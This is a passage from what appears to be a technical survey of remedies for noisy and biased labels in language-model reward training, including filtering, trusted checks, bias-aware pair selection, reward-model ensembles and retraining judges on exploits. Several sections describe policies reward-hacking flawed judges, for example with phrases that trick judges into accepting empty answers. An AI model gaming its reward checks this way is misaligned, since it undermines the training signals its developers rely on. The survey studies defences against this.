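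The filter removes labels that are inconsistent with their neighbours, so it can miss a systematic error. If a labeller always prefers padded answers, its labels on padded answers agree with one another, and the filter may discard the few correct ones instead. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could fail when errors look like a consistent pattern.

### Using trusted labels where the labeller is weakest

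Human labels and exact checks are expensive, so it makes sense to use them where the labeller is most likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which sends an answer to a small language model only when a rule-based checker has rejected it. TinyV raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Checking only the rejected answers works because the rules rarely accept a wrong one. But the language model can accept wrong answers that the rules had rejected, and the study did not report how many.

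The same idea can stabilise a policy that learns from its own majority vote. In one experiment in the survey, providing correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, a proof checker had to approve the majority answer before it counted. One of the resulting policies averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for a policy trained on correct rewards.

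Occasional trusted checks work less well against errors the policy can trigger. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checker with a correct one on some training steps. Using the correct checker on a tenth of the steps was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on half, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

Selecting which preference pairs to keep can undo a labeller's calibration. The labeller whose picks at 0.8 confidence were calibrated overall was right 70% of the time when it picked the longer response and 90% of the time when it picked the shorter one. If a selection rule favours pairs in which it picks the longer response, so that they make up three quarters of the sample, only 75% of its picks at 0.8 are right, and most of the errors favour the longer response.

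Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, therefore choose pairs and estimate the judge's bias together. They model the log-odds that people prefer the first response as $X^\top\theta$, where $X$ is the difference between the two responses' features and $\theta$ is how much people value each feature. The judge's log-odds are $X^\top\theta + W^\top a$, where the second term is its bias. If the more informative response is also the longer one in every chosen pair, the judge's labels can't show whether it is rewarding information or length. The information that remains about $\theta$ is

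$$I = A - C D^{-1} C^\top,$$

where $A$ is the information the labels would give about $\theta$ if the bias were known, $D$ is their information about the bias, and $C$ measures the overlap. In one dimension, with $A = D = 1$ and $C = 0.9$, only 0.19 remains. The method chooses pairs that keep $I$ large in the directions that matter most for the policy.

Du and colleagues tested this on archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. They used 17 judges, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels at a time. Their method reduced regret by 29.1% compared with a version that ignored the overlap. But it predicted human choices with 58.27% accuracy, compared with 58.21% for that version and 58.22% for choosing pairs at random.

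Du and colleagues calculated the regret for an idealised policy and did not train a language model. Their standard was a reward fitted to other human votes. The method also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons labelled by both humans and the judge, which are not included in the label counts above. In simulations, the simpler version did better when there was too little earlier data to learn the judge's bias well.

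### Averaging several labellers

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that labellers don't share. In the example with normally distributed errors, training with a single reward model raised the average overestimate to $s^2/\beta$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors. If $k$ reward models have errors of equal size with correlation $c$ between each two, their average gives an overestimate of

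$$\frac{s^2}{\beta}\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

With $s = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the figure is 2.5 for one reward model. If $c$ is 0.44, which is the correlation between Kohli's judges on RewardBench, the figure is 1.4 for five models and cannot fall below 1.1 with any number of models.

Two studies from 2023, both cited by Agnihotri and Kapoor, are consistent with this pattern. Coste, Anwar and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models help reduce overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

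Gupta and Joshi describe a way of combining verdicts from language-model judges that accounts for shared causes of error. The method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and removed the effect of two phrases that trick judges into accepting empty answers. Neither this study nor Kohli's trained a policy on the combined verdicts.

### Retraining a judge on the exploits it rewards

When a policy finds an exploit, the developer can add examples of it to the judge's training data, labelled as wrong. Gupta and Joshi tested this in the setting where half the runs on MATH had collapsed, mostly into empty responses. They searched for short strings that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. Over ten runs, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. Retraining the judges prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused across two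 datasets.

A new search found strings that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The policies in this test did not find those strings, but a longer run or a stronger policy might. The experiment used only one combination of policy and judge. A similar method, which trained a judge to reject truncated answers, reduced false positives from known trick phrases to 0.1%, but it was tested only on fixed data.

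A developer can also limit when an exploitable judge influences training. In another study in the survey, policies exploited a reward model for reasoning steps when its score was the whole reward. They did not exploit it when the researchers used its score only for groups in which every answer was wrong. With this limit, a policy gains little from exploiting the judge on problems it can already solve.

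### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Error tested against | Labels needed | Effect on the policy | Gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the labeller to state probabilities | Miscalibration | 50,000 annotations | Not tested | Annotations came from a model |
| Order averaging and Platt scaling | Position bias, miscalibration | 1,024 | Matched the answer key on ordinary problems, slightly behind on hard ones | No run without calibration; one run per reward |
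| Updates weighted by confidence | Near ties counted as full wins | None | No model trained | Quality of answers not measured |
| Corrected DPO loss | Random flips | Enough to choose the flip rate | Better than ordinary DPO with added flips | Assumes the same flip rate for every pair |
| Corrected GRPO reward | Random flips, real reward models | About 1,500 for maths | Gains of 2 to 7 points on maths | Similar to larger updates; a related method failed on the model's own mistakes |
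| Easy-to-hard ordering | Errors on close pairs | No human labels | Win rates 4 to 9 points higher | Gain may not come from fewer errors |
| Filtering by optimal transport | Added flips | An estimate of the error rate | Safety scores 0.01 to 0.05 higher | May keep systematic errors |
| Trusted checks on some problems or steps | Wrong majority votes, exploitable errors | 20% of problems, or 10% to 50% of steps | Delayed or prevented collapse | Needs a trusted checker |
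| Choosing pairs with the judge's bias in mind | Systematic judge bias | 32 to 512, plus 8,575 earlier comparisons | No language model trained | Accuracy hardly changed |
| Averaging reward models or judges | Errors that labellers don't share | None extra for judges | Less overoptimization with reward models; untested with judges | Shared errors remain |
| Retraining the judge on known exploits | Exploitable false positives | Examples of each exploit | Prevented all eight collapses | New exploits remained; one policy and judge |
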